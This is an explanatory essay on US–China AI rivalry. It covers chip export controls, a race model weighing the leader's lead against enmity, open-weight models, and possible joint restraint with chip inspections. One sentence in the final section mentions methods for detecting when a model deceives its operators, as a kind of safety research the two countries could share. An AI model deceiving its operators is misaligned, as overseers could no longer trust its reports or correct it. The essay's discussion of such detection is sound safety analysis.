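In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A month earlier, Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the country should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. The government later tightened the rules, and in January 2025 it announced limits on chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew those limits in May. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, provided the government received 25% of the revenue.

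Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently. But the decision could also be consistent with racing. Supporters of such sales argue that Chinese companies will build their own chip industry sooner if they cannot buy American chips. On that view, selling chips gives up some of today's lead to protect a later one.

The best safety argument for export controls is that a leader who is far enough ahead has time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. The 2013 race model partly supports him, since the leader's safety in that model equals its lead divided by enmity.

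But export controls could increase enmity as well as the lead. Suppose they lengthen the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also convince each country that the other wants to dominate it, so enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety then falls slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375. A longer lead also helps only if the leader chooses to use it for safety, and Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

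The effect on the follower is just as uncertain. Controls strict enough to leave China far behind could persuade it to give up the race, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Controls that keep it slightly behind could leave it where a bitter rival takes the greatest risks. This second outcome seems more likely because Chinese models are months behind American ones, though public models reveal little about secret military systems.

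Chips and models also spread in different ways. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, people in any country can download them. China's open-weight releases give other governments an alternative to American AI services, which reduces how much American developers could earn and how much political influence the United States could gain as the only supplier.

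Open model weights probably reduce the military advantage of leading in AI less than the commercial advantage. A government that wants thousands of AI agents to design weapons or improve AI needs many chips as well as a good model, and the most useful model may not have been released. Governments could therefore remain just as afraid of a rival's secret lead even if open weights make AI ordinary in business.

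Both governments also see spreading their own technology as a way to gain influence. The American plan of 2025 encouraged open-weight models and exports of American AI to allies, while keeping restrictions on China. This is a race to become the supplier that other countries depend on, and it rewards low prices and wide use as well as the best model.

### Steps towards joint restraint

The United States and China have taken a few small steps toward cooperating on AI. In November 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries warned of possible catastrophic harm from advanced AI. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. The limits that American developers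 discussed in late 2026 would not bind Chinese developers unless they or their government agreed.

Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety may be possible even if broader agreements fail. Such research would make whoever first builds superintelligence more likely to know how to control it. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's results suggest that a partial improvement in safety could encourage governments to deploy systems they had considered too dangerous. The risk is probably greatest for military AI, where lack of trust in a weapon may be the only reason a government is holding it back. Methods for detecting when a model is deceiving its operators may be safer to share, since they can also give a government reasons not to deploy the model.

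A joint pause would need inspection, because either side could gain by secretly continuing development. Large data centres are difficult to hide, so inspectors could start by counting chips and checking how their owners use them. These checks would become less reliable as better algorithms let developers do the same work with less hardware. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available computers. Inspectors would then have to watch many more places, and an agreement between two governments would no longer be enough.
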